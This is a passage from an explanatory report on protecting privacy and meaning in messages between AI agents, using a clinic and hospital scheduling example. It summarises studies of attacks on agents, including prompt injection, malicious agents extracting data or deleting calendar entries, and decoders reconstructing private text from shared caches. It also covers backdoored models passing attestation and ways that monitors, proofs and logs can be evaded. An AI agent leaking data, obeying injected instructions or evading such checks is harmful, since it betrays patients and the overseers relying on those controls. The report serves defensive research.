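The 84% should also be read with caution, because 576 of the 914 cases come from just 144 ordinary scenarios, which Karthikeyan and colleagues scored four times, once for each type of error. The other 338 are harder cases, including attacks, and agents got about 63% of them right. For the clinic, a wrong answer could mean that a patient with chest pain doesn't get an appointment.

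The 100% result follows more from the design than from the test. If the data is tagged correctly and the wrapper covers every exit, unauthorised people cannot read what comes out, whatever the model does. AgentCrypt stopped safely in all 120 queries for data with a missing tag, but it enforces a wrong tag as if it were correct. It also doesn't limit how much an authorised recipient gets. If the cardiology department holds the key to the whole cardiac history, the records agent can send all of it when one paragraph would be enough, so the clinic would still need something like MNC to choose that paragraph.

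### When differential privacy helps

Karthikeyan and colleagues suggest differential privacy for limiting what people can infer from decrypted results. It adds random noise so that no one person's data changes the output much. Formally, a method *M* is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets *D* and *D*′ that differ in one person's data and any set of outputs *O*,

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *O*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *O*]

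A smaller ε gives stronger protection. Differential privacy works well for aggregates. If the clinic wants to publish how many patients it referred to cardiology this month, a standard method with ε = 0.5 changes the count by about two on average. That hardly matters when the true figure is 130, and nobody can tell with confidence whether a particular patient was counted. The privacy loss from repeated releases adds up here as well, so ten releases at ε = 0.5 can weaken protection as much as one at ε = 5.

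Free text is harder to protect. Karthikeyan and colleagues call differential privacy for chats an open problem and cite an attack that succeeded almost half the time against one system that tries to provide it.

Differential privacy is unsuitable for scheduling a single patient's appointment, because a useful answer has to depend on that patient. Suppose the hospital asks whether the patient can come on Monday. With ε = 0.5, the booking agent could give the right answer at most 62% of the time. To be right 99% of the time, it would need an ε of about 4.6, which allows a "yes" to be 99 times as likely when the patient is free as when they are not.

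## Protecting the meaning of messages between agents

The hospital can misunderstand the booking agent's message even when the agent discloses only what is necessary. Suppose the agent sends a minimal request for a patient with chest pain and marks it "urgent". The clinic uses "urgent" for patients who should see a specialist within two weeks. The hospital calls those patients "priority" and uses "urgent" for anyone it should see within two months, so its scheduling agent offers a slot in seven weeks. The patient waits five weeks too long, even though nobody has leaked data, exceeded a permission or attacked either system.

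Researchers call work on such problems semantic communication, a term they use in two ways. In the first sense, agents exchange requests in ordinary language or structured terms, and both sides should understand them the same way. The second sense comes from network engineering. A neural network at the sender transmits only the features of an image, sound or text that matter for a task, and a second network at the receiver rebuilds the meaning. In both senses, communication succeeds if the receiver gets the intended meaning, even if some symbols are lost.

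### Why a signed message can still go wrong

Encryption stops outsiders from reading the clinic's request. A signature lets the hospital confirm that the clinic sent it and that nobody altered it. Neither ensures that the hospital interprets the request as the clinic intended, so the hospital can verify that the word "urgent" is unaltered and still apply its own definition.

An attacker can exploit the same gap by injecting an instruction that leads the booking agent to request the wrong procedure, since the agent signs that request with its genuine key. Budzyn, Brodzik and Szczepkowski (2026) point out in *Cryptographically Secure Agent-to-Agent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* that a secure channel cannot guarantee that a message still fits the task its sender was authorised to perform.

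Messages can also omit details that the receiving agent needs. *A Layered Protocol Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (Fleming, Muscariello et al., 2025) gives the example of "book a ticket to New York", which any agent can parse but which doesn't specify the airport, date or class. The receiving agent has to guess, ask or refuse. If it guesses, the sender may not find out that it did until the ticket arrives.

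### Agent languages of the 1990s

Agent researchers first tried to standardise the meaning of messages in the 1990s. KQML (Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language) grew out of US defence research, and the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), a standards body, later produced its own language. In both, a message combines content, such as "the 09:20 slot is free", with a performative, the act the sender performs by sending the message, such as informing or asking.

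FIPA defined these acts by the sender's state of mind. For example, an agent may "inform" another of something only if it believes it. In 1998 the computer scientist Michael Wooldridge objected that nobody could test whether a program obeyed such a rule whenever it communicated, and *Verifying that Agents Implement a Communication Language* (Wooldridge, 1999) restates the argument. Testing the form of the messages is trivial, but testing their meaning requires establishing what the program believes, and there was no way to do that.

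Language models don't remove this difficulty. The hospital's scheduling agent can write that it sincerely believes the slot is free, but that statement is another message with the same problem.

Wooldridge's remedy replaces belief with a kind of knowledge that has a precise definition for any program. Write *g* ~ᵢ *g*′ if agent *i*'s own program is in the same state in two possible states of the whole system, *g* and *g*′. Then:

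*i* knows φ in *g* if φ is true in every *g*′ with *g* ~ᵢ *g*′

Suppose the hospital's program reads its calendar, finds 09:20 free and informs the clinic. If another program could take the slot before the message is sent, the slot could be gone while the first program's memory stayed the same. The first program therefore doesn't know that the slot is free, and its message breaks the rule. If it locks the calendar before reading, this can't happen and the message is correct.

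This language, which Wooldridge offered as a proof of concept, also lets an agent promise to do something before a condition becomes true, or not to do it until then. The hospital could promise not to forward the referral until the patient consents. But testing any of these messages requires the program and a model of everything that runs alongside it, and the hospital is unlikely to give the clinic either. For an agent built on a large language model, even the hospital could not work through all the possible states.

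### Defining messages by public commitments

Singh responded to the same problem by defining a message's meaning in terms of the social commitments it creates. The message "the 09:20 slot is yours" commits the hospital to keeping the slot for the patient, whatever the hospital's agent believed when it sent the message. This suits agents with different owners, because these agents may have reasons to be insincere.

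| Meaning depends on | "The 09:20 slot is yours" is correct if | To check it, one needs |
|---|---|---|
| Belief (FIPA) | The hospital's agent believes it | The agent's beliefs |
| Knowledge (Wooldridge) | The slot is reserved in every state that the program cannot tell apart from the present one | The program and a model of the system around it |
| Commitment (Singh) | The hospital keeps the slot | The messages and what happened afterwards |

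The clinic can check only the last of these from outside, and only for events it can see. It will learn whether the hospital saw the patient at 09:20. But if the hospital promises to delete the referral after 30 days, the clinic has a record of the promise and cannot see whether the hospital kept it. Such checks also reveal a broken commitment only after the harm is done, so they are more useful for settling a dispute over a deposit than for protecting a medical record.

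Neither KQML nor FIPA's language became the common language of today's agents. Labrou, Finin and Peng complained at the time that arguments over semantics had drawn attention away from practical issues that robust systems also depended on. In *Beyond Message Passing*, Yuan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) attribute the languages' decline to their reliance on hand-built ontologies (formal descriptions of the concepts in a field), which were hard to scale and to connect with web services.

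Newer protocols, by contrast, do little to protect meaning. Yuan and colleagues compared 18 of them in April 2026 and found increasingly mature support for delivering messages and defining their format, but little for clarifying a request, aligning context or verifying that an action matches what the sender meant. Developers handle these tasks in prompts and custom code, which other organisations cannot see or rely on. MCP and A2A can ensure that the clinic's request is well formed, but neither would detect the two meanings of "urgent".

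### Agreeing on a vocabulary first

Fleming and colleagues, who all work at the network company Cisco, would add this missing step to the protocol itself. They first published their proposal in November 2025 and later revised it to include tests with 2026 models. Before the agents start work, their software settles on a shared context, which is a machine-readable list of the concepts, tasks and required details in one field. Each list has a name and a version number. At the clinic, it would work like this:

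1. The booking agent's software announces which vocabularies it supports, such as version 2.1 of one for referrals.
2. The hospital's software selects one that it supports too.
3. The clinic's software locks the choice, and from then on every message has to fit that vocabulary.
4. Before sending a request, the software links each part of it to a defined term. It might link "urgent" to a field called "longest acceptable wait" and find that it needs a number of days.
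5. If a term is undefined or has several meanings, the software sends a formal query about that field instead of letting the model guess.
6. The hospital's software checks the finished message against the vocabulary before its language model reads it.

The researchers tested steps 4 and 5 on general-knowledge questions and flight bookings. They compared the layer with a model that had to guess and one that could ask for clarification in ordinary language. The table shows the share of ambiguous requests that each handled correctly:

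| Requests and model | Guess | Ask in ordinary language | Semantic layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| General questions, Claude Sonnet | 35% | 44% | 52% |
| General questions, Gemma | 25% | 28% | 38% |
| Flight bookings, Claude Sonnet | 0% | 67% | 72% |
| Flight bookings, Gemma | 16% | 75% | 88% |

Fleming and colleagues emphasise the gains over guessing. For flight bookings, most of the gain came from simply being able to ask. For general questions, asking in ordinary language achieved only about half of the gain with Claude Sonnet and a quarter with Gemma. The layer improved accuracy by 5 to 13 percentage points over asking in ordinary language. The smallest gain is about three requests, since only 57 requests in the flight data were ambiguous. The test also made asking look easier than it is, because a program that always had the right answer replied to every query.

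The vocabulary itself mattered only for the general questions. When the researchers hid the list of possible meanings from Claude Sonnet, its accuracy on those questions fell from 51% to 35% on a smaller sample, but its accuracy on flight bookings stayed at 72%. A model can detect that a booking request is missing an airline without a list of airlines, but it can't detect that a term, such as "urgent" at the clinic, has a second meaning it has never encountered.

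Fleming and colleagues left security out of scope, so an organisation that adopted the layer would have to add it. An attacker who could tamper with the opening exchange might get both sides to use an old vocabulary with looser rules. Two files could also carry the same version number but different definitions. The clinic and the hospital should therefore sign the exchange and identify the vocabulary by a hash of its contents. The proposal also lets agents add newly agreed meanings to the shared context. A person should have to approve any such change to a medical term, since a compromised agent could otherwise redefine "urgent" for everyone who uses the vocabulary.

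### Orange's design

Budzyn and colleagues, who work at the telecommunications company Orange, published a design in October 2026 that starts from cryptography. For the clinic's referral, it would combine four protections:

- **A credential for one task.** The clinic gives the booking agent a short-lived credential for this referral. It includes a cryptographic commitment to a policy on what the request may contain.
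- **A connection built to withstand quantum computers.** The agents verify each other's identity, then agree on an encryption key by combining a current method with a newer one that should resist quantum attacks. Otherwise, someone could record the referral now and decrypt it years later, when it may still be sensitive.
- **A signed envelope.** A signature on the message itself stays valid when other agents pass it along. The envelope uses a format with only one way to write each message, because an intermediary that rewrites ordinary JSON (a common text format for data) can change the bytes and break the signature without changing the content.
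- **A proof about the content.** The booking agent attaches a zero-knowledge proof, which establishes that the message satisfies the policy and reveals nothing else.

The last protection comes closest to protecting meaning. An agent relaying the encrypted referral could use the proof to confirm that the referral fits the agreed format without reading it. But the proof covers only rules expressed as mathematical constraints. Budzyn and colleagues acknowledge that a hallucinated or malicious message still gets a valid proof if it conforms to the policy. For example, "urgent" would pass if the policy allowed that value.

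Orange's design is an architecture and not a working system, so no one has measured its speed or its resistance to attack. Budzyn and colleagues expect the recipient to verify a proof in milliseconds, but say that producing one could add unacceptable delays to the time the language model takes. Messages would also grow with each hand-over, because every agent adds its own proof. Post-quantum signatures would make them larger still, at 2,420 to 4,627 bytes for one standard method compared with 64 for a common current one. For a clinic and a hospital that communicate directly, the first three protections would probably be worth having without the proof, because the hospital can decrypt the request and check its fields itself.

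### The firewall study

*Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that limits what an outside agent can say and learn. In the test, an assistant with access to a fictional user's calendar, emails, medical data and purchases plans a trip with an external travel agent. The travel agent may be honest, or it may try to extract private data, sell unneeded extras or get the assistant to delete calendar entries. A dishonest one gives plausible reasons for its requests, such as needing the user's purchase history to suggest suitable activities.

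Three "firewalls" surround the assistant:

- The input firewall rewrites the travel agent's messages as a structured list of items, costs, dates, options and requests, and removes any persuasion.
- The data firewall rewrites the user's data before the assistant sees it, keeping only as much detail as the task needs. It never sees the conversation with the travel agent, which therefore can't influence it.
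- The trajectory firewall compares the assistant's chosen action with a set of rules and tries to correct the action if it breaks one.

The researchers had GPT-4 write the rules for the data and trajectory firewalls from records of earlier honest and malicious conversations. They then ran each experiment 40 times, ten for each of four fictional users, with the November 2024 version of GPT-4o. A language model judged whether each attack had succeeded.

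| Attacker's goal | Basic assistant | Assistant told to stick to the task | Data and trajectory firewalls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learn medical data | 70% | 35% | 0% |
| Learn about previous trips | 42% | 15% | 0% |
| Learn purchase history | 42% | 32% | 2% |
| Learn the access code for a hotel booking | 30% | 25% | 0% |
| Learn calendar entries | 25% | 10% | 0% |
| Delete a calendar entry | 45% | 22% | 0% |

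The firewalls reduced leaks from as much as 70% to at most 2%, and successful deletions from 45% to zero. The data firewall can prevent deletions by hiding the calendar entries the attacker wants deleted. The attacker wanted the assistant to clear a day just before or after the trip, but the rewritten calendar left out everything outside the trip's dates. The researchers derived the data rules from a single kind of attack on one user, but the rules also worked for the other users and kinds of data.

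The results in the table don't show that converting messages into a fixed format protects privacy, because none of them used the input firewall. Abdelnabi and colleagues tested that firewall only against overselling. When they added it to the other two firewalls, the average number of unneeded extras fell from 0.50 to 0.40 per trip, and the average number of times the assistant passed over the cheapest option fell from 0.60 to 0.30.

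A revised version from 2026 fills this gap. It keeps the data firewall, drops the trajectory firewall and converts incoming messages more strictly. A language model still converts each message, but ordinary software then checks the result against a fixed list of fields and permitted values. When a travel agent asks for prescription details for a "medical compatibility check", the request does not get through because the list has no such field.

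The revision tests newer models against 864 attacks in travel, real estate and insurance. Fewer than 4% of the security attacks succeeded. In travel planning with GPT-5, 88.5% of privacy attacks succeeded without the firewalls. With them, 6.4% succeeded against users whose conversations had helped produce the rules, and 9.1% against other users. For Claude Sonnet 4 and two Gemini 2.5 models, 6% to 10% succeeded with the firewalls. The plans were about as good with the firewalls as without them, or better.

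The researchers also compared their system with an adaptation of AirGapAgent, an earlier defence that either releases a piece of data in full or blocks it. The table shows how often attackers obtained each kind of data from GPT-5:

| Data the attacker wanted | All-or-nothing filter | Two firewalls |
|---|---|---|
| Useful for the task | 76.2% | 23.8% |
| Related to the task but private | 66.7% | 4.2% |
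| Unrelated | 64.6% | 0% |

The filter fails on useful data because it must release the whole item, whereas the data firewall can generalize an address to "London region". The remaining privacy leaks (23.8%) are mostly cases where the assistant disclosed more detail than necessary, such as "rock climbing and scuba diving" when "high-risk adventure activities" would have been enough. None of them involved an attacker getting past the software check.

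About three-quarters of the remaining security failures involved unneeded products, mainly insurance, that the travel agent or its counterpart had offered in the correct format. A fixed format removes the sales talk but doesn't filter out unwanted products, false prices or invented ratings. Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest that it may even make lies harder to spot, because the assistant no longer sees the surrounding text that might have exposed them. They also assume that the user's own data contains no planted instructions, so the clinic would still need protection against such instructions in a scanned letter.

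### What a fixed vocabulary costs

A fixed vocabulary makes checking easier because software can compare every field with a list. It also limits how much one message can disclose. If a booking request consists of one of 20 departments, one of three levels of urgency and one of 40 slots, there are 20 × 3 × 40 = 2,400 possible requests, so each can carry at most log₂ 2,400, or about 11 bits of information. A comment field of 200 characters can carry more than a thousand bits. A low limit is useful because permitted messages can carry hidden content even if every field looks correct. But single bits add up over many messages, as the patient's refusals of certain afternoons showed, so the clinic also needs a limit on the total.

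Agents limited to this vocabulary can't arrange anything its designers left out. If the patient needs an interpreter and the vocabulary has no field for one, the booking agent has to omit the request or hand the job to a person. Adding a free-text field solves this but reopens the channel the vocabulary had closed. Abdelnabi and colleagues expect the approach to work best in areas such as travel and insurance, where designers can list most of what people need to say. They expect weaker protection for open-ended collaboration, where more fields would have to hold free text.

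In the 1990s, people had to build agents that could use the formal language. A language model can now translate an ordinary request into it, which takes less work. The translation adds one short model call per message for each firewall, and Abdelnabi and colleagues think small specialised models could do the translation. The translating model can still make mistakes, so the fields should leave little room for interpretation. "Longest acceptable wait: 14 days" is safer than any word for urgency because both sides count days the same way.

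The clinic can use different kinds of messages for different purposes. It could require fixed fields for any message that triggers an action, such as a booking, a payment or a disclosure. For unusual needs, it could include a code that means "please telephone", so that two people settle the matter. If the same need comes up every week, the clinic and the hospital can add a field for it in the next version of the message format.

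### When agents share internal states instead of words

Some developers instead have agents communicate without words. When a language model reads a text, it computes two lists of numbers, called keys and values, for each word or part of a word. It stores them in a key-value cache, or KV cache, so that it doesn't have to process the text again. One agent can pass this cache to another, which then continues without rereading the text. This saves computation and preserves detail that a written summary would lose.

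Passing on an agent's cache also preserves what a summary was meant to leave out. Suppose the records agent has read the patient's whole file, including the psychiatric notes, and writes a referral that mentions only the heart condition. An enforcement point can check that text. If the agent passes on its cache instead, the numbers in it still reflect the notes, and nobody can find the notes by reading the cache.

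*LCGuard* (Asif, Amiri and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an attacker could recover such data by training a separate model, called a decoder, to reconstruct the private text from the cache. These attacks succeeded 87.1% of the time in a chain of four agents running Qwen3-4B, a small open model.

Their defence, LCGuard, transforms the cache before another agent receives it. They train the transformation against a decoder of this kind. At each round, the decoder gets better at reconstructing the private text, and then the transformation changes to make reconstruction harder while keeping the cache useful for the task. If φ stands for the settings of the transformation and ψ for those of the decoder, the training seeks

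min over φ, max over ψ: *L*(task) − β *L*(reconstruction)

Each *L* measures error, so the transformation aims for few errors on the task and many in the reconstruction, and the decoder aims for few in the reconstruction. A larger β gives more weight to privacy. (The formula printed in the paper has a plus sign, which doesn't fit the training that Asif and colleagues describe.)

The table gives results for the same four-agent chain. Helpfulness is a score from 0 to 1.

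| Protection | Attacks that succeeded | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1% | 0.78 |
| PrivAct, which trains agents to follow privacy rules | 84.5% | 0.61 |
| ADAPT, which adds random noise | 33.2% | 0.29 |
| LCGuard, trained on one connection at a time | 25.9% | 0.65 |
| LCGuard, trained on all connections together | 21.6% | 0.71 |

PrivAct hardly helped because it governs agents' behavior rather than the contents of their caches. Adding noise protected the data but destroyed much of the information the next agent needed. LCGuard worked better when the researchers trained it against a decoder with access to every cache in the system, since an attacker can combine traces that reveal little separately. Results were similar with a larger model, Gemma-2-9B, where the attack success rate fell from 88.5% to 20.5%.

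About one attack in five succeeded even against the best version. The protection was trained and tested against particular decoders, and a stronger one might recover more. The clinic would do better to keep the psychiatric notes out of the records agent's context from the start, because a cache can't reveal text that the model never read. It should also require text or fixed fields wherever a rule limits what may pass, as with Minimum-Necessary Communication. LCGuard is better suited to agents that may all see the same data and share caches to save time. It is unlikely to help between the clinic and the hospital, because Asif and colleagues leave agents with different model architectures to future work.

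### Learned encoders in networks

In semantic communication, network engineers also send lists of numbers instead of words, but they do it to reduce traffic. A neural network called an encoder might turn a video into a short description of the features that matter, and a decoder at the other end reconstructs what the recipient needs. Budzyn and colleagues describe semantic communication as a likely part of 6G, the next generation of mobile networks, but say the field is still developing. Researchers have yet to agree on how to measure the quality of such a transmission.

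The sender and receiver need the same knowledge base, which is the context, vocabulary and algorithms that give the numbers their meaning. Suppose the clinic updates its encoder so that code 212 means "chest pain at rest", while the hospital's older decoder reads it as "chest pain on exertion". The hospital then receives a plausible but wrong description, with no sign of an error. Budzyn and colleagues warn that such mismatches can spread failures from one agent to the next. To prevent this, each message should identify the versions of the encoder and knowledge base it uses, and the receiver should reject any message whose versions don't match its own.

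An attacker can also change the meaning with alterations too small for anyone to notice. Take a simple decoder that multiplies each of 1,000 received numbers by a weight, adds up the results and reports "urgent" if the total is positive. Let every weight be 0.05 or −0.05, and suppose the true total is 2. An attacker who knows the weights shifts each number by just 0.05, always in the direction that lowers the total. The total changes by

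1,000 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 2.5

and falls to −0.5, so the decoder reports "not urgent". If random interference shifted each number by the same amount in a random direction, most of the shifts would cancel out and the total would typically change by only about 0.08. A decoder can therefore pass every test with ordinary noise and still fail against a deliberate attack. Real decoders are more complicated, but small changes can add up in them in much the same way.

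The attacker could make these changes to the original image, to the signal in transit or, by tampering with training data, to the encoder itself. A common defence is adversarial training, in which developers include such altered examples when they train the decoder. It helps most against the kinds of change they included. Another defence is to decode several randomly disturbed copies of a message and take the majority answer. This can guarantee that no change below a certain size alters the result, but it takes more computation and tends to lower accuracy.

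Digital signatures, the usual protection against tampering, are hard to combine with learned decoders. A signature check fails if a single bit changes, whereas a learned decoder is designed to recover the meaning despite transmission errors. The network can correct all the errors before checking the signature, but it then loses some of the efficiency gained by tolerating them. If it skips the signature, it has to rely on the decoder to resist deliberate changes.

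Budzyn and colleagues also expect learned descriptions to protect privacy by making the original input harder to reconstruct. The attacks on KV caches are a reason to test this before relying on it, although an encoder trained to discard detail may well leak less than a complete cache. The clinic could reasonably use a learned encoder for the picture in a video consultation, where a small error does little harm. It should send the patient's identity, the longest acceptable wait and the appointment time as ordinary signed data.

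## Checking the controls of another organisation

The clinic can test its own controls but not those of the hospital, whose scheduling agent will receive the referral. The hospital could promise good controls in a contract, but so could a careless or dishonest partner. The clinic therefore needs evidence, and the kind of evidence depends on what it wants to know about the hospital's controls.

| What the clinic wants to know | Evidence that could show it | What the clinic must still trust |
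|---|---|---|
| Who runs the agent | A signed identity credential | The issuer of the credential, and the hospital's care of its keys |
| Which code and model are running | Remote attestation | The chip maker, the machine's physical security and whoever vouches for the code |
| Which policy the hospital enforces | Attestation of the enforcement point, or a zero-knowledge proof that a message passed the policy | That every action goes through the enforcement point |
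| What happened in this session | A signed log | That the logging software missed nothing |
| Whether the hospital deleted the referral | A log entry from attested software | That no other copy exists |

For the first row, the protocol design *InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, August 2026) proposes an identity card that ties an agent to its developer, code package, operator and the place where it runs. A partner can verify each of these separately, so a thief with the operator's credentials still couldn't pass off different code as the developer's. However, a global registry endorses every card, so the clinic and the hospital would both have to trust the registry.

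### Remote attestation, step by step

Attestation depends on a trusted execution environment (TEE), an area that the hardware isolates from everything else on the machine, including the operating system. Intel, AMD, Arm and Nvidia all offer versions. If the hospital ran its scheduling agent in one, the clinic could check it like this:

1. **Measurement.** When the agent starts, the hardware computes a hash of its code and initial state. Changing a single line of code would change the hash.
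2. **Hardware signature.** The clinic sends a random number. The hardware signs a report containing the hash, the clinic's number and a public key that the agent has just created. The random number prevents the hospital from reusing an old report.
3. **Comparison.** The clinic checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificates. It then compares the hash with the value it expects for a version it trusts, and checks that the machine's firmware is up to date.
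4. **Release of a key.** If everything matches, the clinic encrypts the key to the referral with the agent's public key. Only the program inside that TEE can then open the referral.

Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes research on a similar arrangement for the company's own models, in which only servers that prove they are trustworthy can read the data.

The third step is difficult because the clinic needs an expected value it can trust. If the hospital supplies the value, a match shows only that the hospital runs the program it claims to run. The clinic could instead build the program from published source code and compute the hash. If the code is secret, the clinic needs an auditor who has read it and will vouch for the hash.

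*When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, May 2026), a survey of trusted hardware for agents, identifies the infrastructure operator as the main adversary that TEEs are designed to stop. At the hospital, this might be a cloud company whose administrators could otherwise read the agent's memory. The protection causes a fairly small loss of throughput, 4–8% on Nvidia's H100 processors in benchmarks reported in the survey, although researchers have done little testing with the largest models or with many agents sharing a processor.

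A TEE gives much less protection against the other adversaries. It runs an agent compromised by prompt injection just as it runs any other. A model with a backdoor from its training also passes attestation, because the backdoor was there before the model was measured. The protection does not extend outside the TEE. If the scheduling agent copies the referral into an ordinary hospital database, the agent's attestation report does not cover what happens there. Forough and colleagues found that none of the deployed frameworks protects the searchable databases in which agents keep long-term memories. The clinic should therefore ask which systems the referral will pass through and which of them can attest.

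Another weakness is that whoever controls the machine may be able to restart a TEE from an older snapshot. The code would still match the expected hash, but the agent might be working from a list of permissions that the clinic has since revoked. Preventing this takes an extra mechanism, such as a counter that can only go up.

### Chains of attested agents

The four steps let one party check one program, but the hospital's scheduling agent may pass part of the job to an imaging agent, which calls a tool on a third machine. The clinic has checked the scheduling agent, which has checked the imaging agent. Forough and colleagues say that whether the clinic can trust the imaging agent depends on what each check established, how the agents delegate, and whether anyone authorised the scheduling agent to check others on the clinic's behalf. No one has yet proposed a complete method for combining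 checks along a chain. The survey also found nothing in the MCP and A2A specifications for carrying attestation evidence, so the clinic and the hospital would have to agree on their own format.

Omega, a research platform in the survey, handles part of the problem by including an agent's attested identity in its messages. Other agents can then check the software that sent a message before they act on it.

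Even a complete chain would show only which code ran at each step, not whether the original intent survived delegation. Suppose the clinic asks for a heart scan without contrast dye because the patient is allergic to it. The scheduling agent asks the imaging agent for "a standard heart scan", which uses the dye. Both agents run the code the clinic approved, and every report is genuine. The clinic would need to send the allergy as a required field that each agent must pass on unchanged, and have the last agent return it for checking.

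### The 2025 attacks on trusted hardware

In 2025 researchers published three physical attacks on TEEs, called Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. In each, the attacker inserts a small device between the memory and the motherboard to observe or interfere with the encrypted data passing through. The first two worked only on DDR4, an older type of memory. SecurityWeek reports that TEE.fail works on the newer DDR5 and therefore on Intel's and AMD's latest protections. It also breaks attestation for Nvidia's graphics processors, which rely on those protections. This is worse for the clinic than a data leak, because an attacker who can produce a valid attestation report can make unprotected software look protected.

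The manufacturers replied that they had never promised to stop such attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigations. After WireTap, The Hacker News (2025) reported advice to keep servers in physically secure places and to choose cloud providers with independent physical security. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) objects that these enclaves are supposed to withstand physical access.

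Who is right depends largely on who owns the machine. If the hospital rents a server from a large cloud company, an attacker would have to get into a guarded data centre. If the hospital runs the agent on its own server, the organisation being checked has the physical access and operating system control that TEE.fail requires. Attestation is therefore weakest against a dishonest partner with its own hardware. The clinic could ask the hospital to use an independent data centre, but the clinic would need separate evidence of where the machine is.

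Some attacks don't require physical access to the machine. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) responds to researchers who showed that a malicious cloud host can infer data from how a protected program uses shared parts of the processor. Intel says that developers can prevent this by following its programming guidance. The clinic can't tell from a hash whether the developers followed it, so this is another thing for an auditor to check.

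### Proving that a message passed a policy

A zero-knowledge proof doesn't require trust in a chip maker. Suppose the hospital's agreement with the clinic allows the hospital to send at most 30 days of the patient's history to an outside imaging centre. The hospital doesn't want to show the clinic its request to the centre, because the request includes prices.

Let *x* be the number of days in the request, in this case 25. The hospital first commits to the request by publishing a value that fixes its contents without revealing them. It then proves that it knows numbers satisfying these equations:

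- 30 − *x* = *b*₀ + 2*b*₁ + 4*b*₂ + 8*b*₃ + 16*b*₄
- *b*(*b* − 1) = 0 for each of the five *b*s

The second line forces each *b* to be 0 or 1, so the right-hand side of the first line can't be negative and *x* can't exceed 30. Here 30 − 25 = 5 = 1 + 4, so *b*₀ and *b*₂ are 1 and the others are 0. Six similar equations rule out a negative *x*, bringing the total to twelve.

Typically, the proof system combines the equations into one large expression and tests it at a random point that the hospital couldn't predict when it made its commitment, so a false claim has almost no chance of passing. The hospital also adds random values to its answers, so the clinic learns that *x* is within the limit but not that it is 25.

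The proof must also show that *x* comes from the request the hospital sent, which usually means computing a hash inside the proof. Proving the hash takes more work than proving the twelve equations. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), a system for proving the output of language models, provides the closest available timing. One of its components proves a hash in 64-byte steps that take 2.8 microseconds each. A 2,048-byte request needs 33 steps, or about 90 microseconds.

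The same system took 92.5 seconds to prove 4,096 text tokens (words or parts of words) from a model with 32 billion parameters, which is about a million times as long. This ratio is only a rough guide, because the hashing figure comes from a fast graphics processor and leaves out fixed overhead and the work of hiding the contents. A complete proof of a small check would therefore take longer. But the check is still much smaller, since it involves a few equations and a short hash, whereas Sable has to commit to about 600 billion numbers to prove 16,384 tokens from that model.

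### Proving what a model wrote

Methods for proving which model produced a reply are improving quickly. *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (Anthropic, 2026), published in November, introduced FlashProve, which lets a provider commit to a model once and then prove that a reply came from that model and not from a cheaper substitute. Anthropic calls this "intermediate progress", according to *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026).

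*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) and *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) both check random samples of the computation instead of all of it. The second paper also timed an older system, zkLLM, for comparison.

| System | Model | Reported proving time | Hides the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 388 s for one inference | Yes |
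| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 92.5 s for 4,096 tokens | No |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion, of which each token uses 16 billion | 111 tokens per second, in batches | Yes |
| FlashProve-Next | Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 450 s for one set of spot checks | By design, but the proof of this is incomplete |

The FlashProve figure comes from Solberg and applies to batches of 24 passages of 1,024 tokens each. A batch therefore takes nearly four minutes. By default, each proof checks only one token of the reply. An optional setting checks every token, but against a looser standard.

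Proving still takes much longer than running the model. Solberg reports that it takes 41 to 50 times as long with Sable, and Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports 70 to 95 times as long with FlashProve. A Sable proof of a 4,096-token request costs only about 6.4 cents, but it is 135 megabytes and takes 19 seconds to verify.

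Sable and FlashProve also prove a modified model. Ordinary models use rounded decimals, and the results can vary slightly with the hardware, so these systems replace the model with a version that uses only whole numbers. Sable's version of the 32-billion-parameter model chose the same next token as the original at 86.3% of positions in one test. Two other models converted this way scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of knowledge and mathematics, so the different choices don't necessarily make the model much worse. But as Song points out, a hospital that runs the ordinary version can't use the proof.

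Song's spot checks work with the ordinary version and tolerate normal rounding. At the default settings, however, a provider could skip just under half of the computation on every reply and still pass. Stricter settings are possible, but the proofs then require more resources. The method in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* is far faster, taking 5.8 milliseconds to commit to a whole computation. It reveals the weights it samples, so it suits models whose weights are already public.

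The clinic would gain little from any of these proofs. If the scheduling agent writes "no slots before March", a proof could show that a particular model wrote this after reading certain inputs. The proof couldn't show that the calendar was accurate, and Song excludes the truth of outside tools' results from what is proved. The proof would still be valid if a prompt injection had reached the model.

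A proof of a policy check has a similar limit. If somebody had written 365 days into the policy instead of 30, the hospital could send a year of the patient's history with a valid proof. People still have to judge whether the policy suits the purpose.

Of the two, the clinic should ask for the policy check. The hospital can prove that a message passed its enforcement point without proving anything about the model that wrote it. This proof takes fewer resources and addresses what the clinic cares about.

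### What a signed log can and can't show

To find out what happened during a session, the clinic needs a record. In InterSAGE, each entry in an agent's log names the agent, the action, its parameters, the result, the session and the time. It also contains a hash of the previous entry and a signature. Suppose the hospital's log has four entries:

1. Received the referral
2. Read the free slots
3. Sent a request to the imaging centre
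4. Offered a slot to the clinic

If someone removes the third entry, the hash in the fourth no longer matches the entry before it. An attacker who controls the agent's model can't repair the mismatch, because the signing key is in a protected component that Zou and colleagues call the kernel. The agent can ask the kernel to sign a new entry but can't obtain the key or rewrite old entries.

Matching hashes show that nobody has altered the recorded entries, but not that the record is complete. If the request to the imaging centre bypassed the kernel, the log would have no entry for it and every hash would still match. The hospital could also cut off the end of the log, or keep two logs and show a different one to each partner. Song describes a signed receipt as "a statement by the party whose cheating we want to detect". The same applies to a log whose kernel the hospital controls, unless the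 hospital can attest the kernel.

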